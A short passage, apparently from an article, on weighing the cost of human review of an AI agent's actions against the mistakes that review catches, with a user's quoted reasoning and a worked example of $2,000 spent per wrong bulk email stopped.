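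Some users make the calculation informally. Kunsman told Vorwerck that he weighs the time saved against the mistakes Claude could make and "how catastrophic that would be". A company can also use past reviews to check its categories. Suppose its staff reviewed 3,000 bulk emails from an agent last year, at $2 each, and stopped three that were wrong. The company paid $2,000 for each mistake it prevented, so reviewing bulk emails was worthwhile if a wrong one would have cost more than that.
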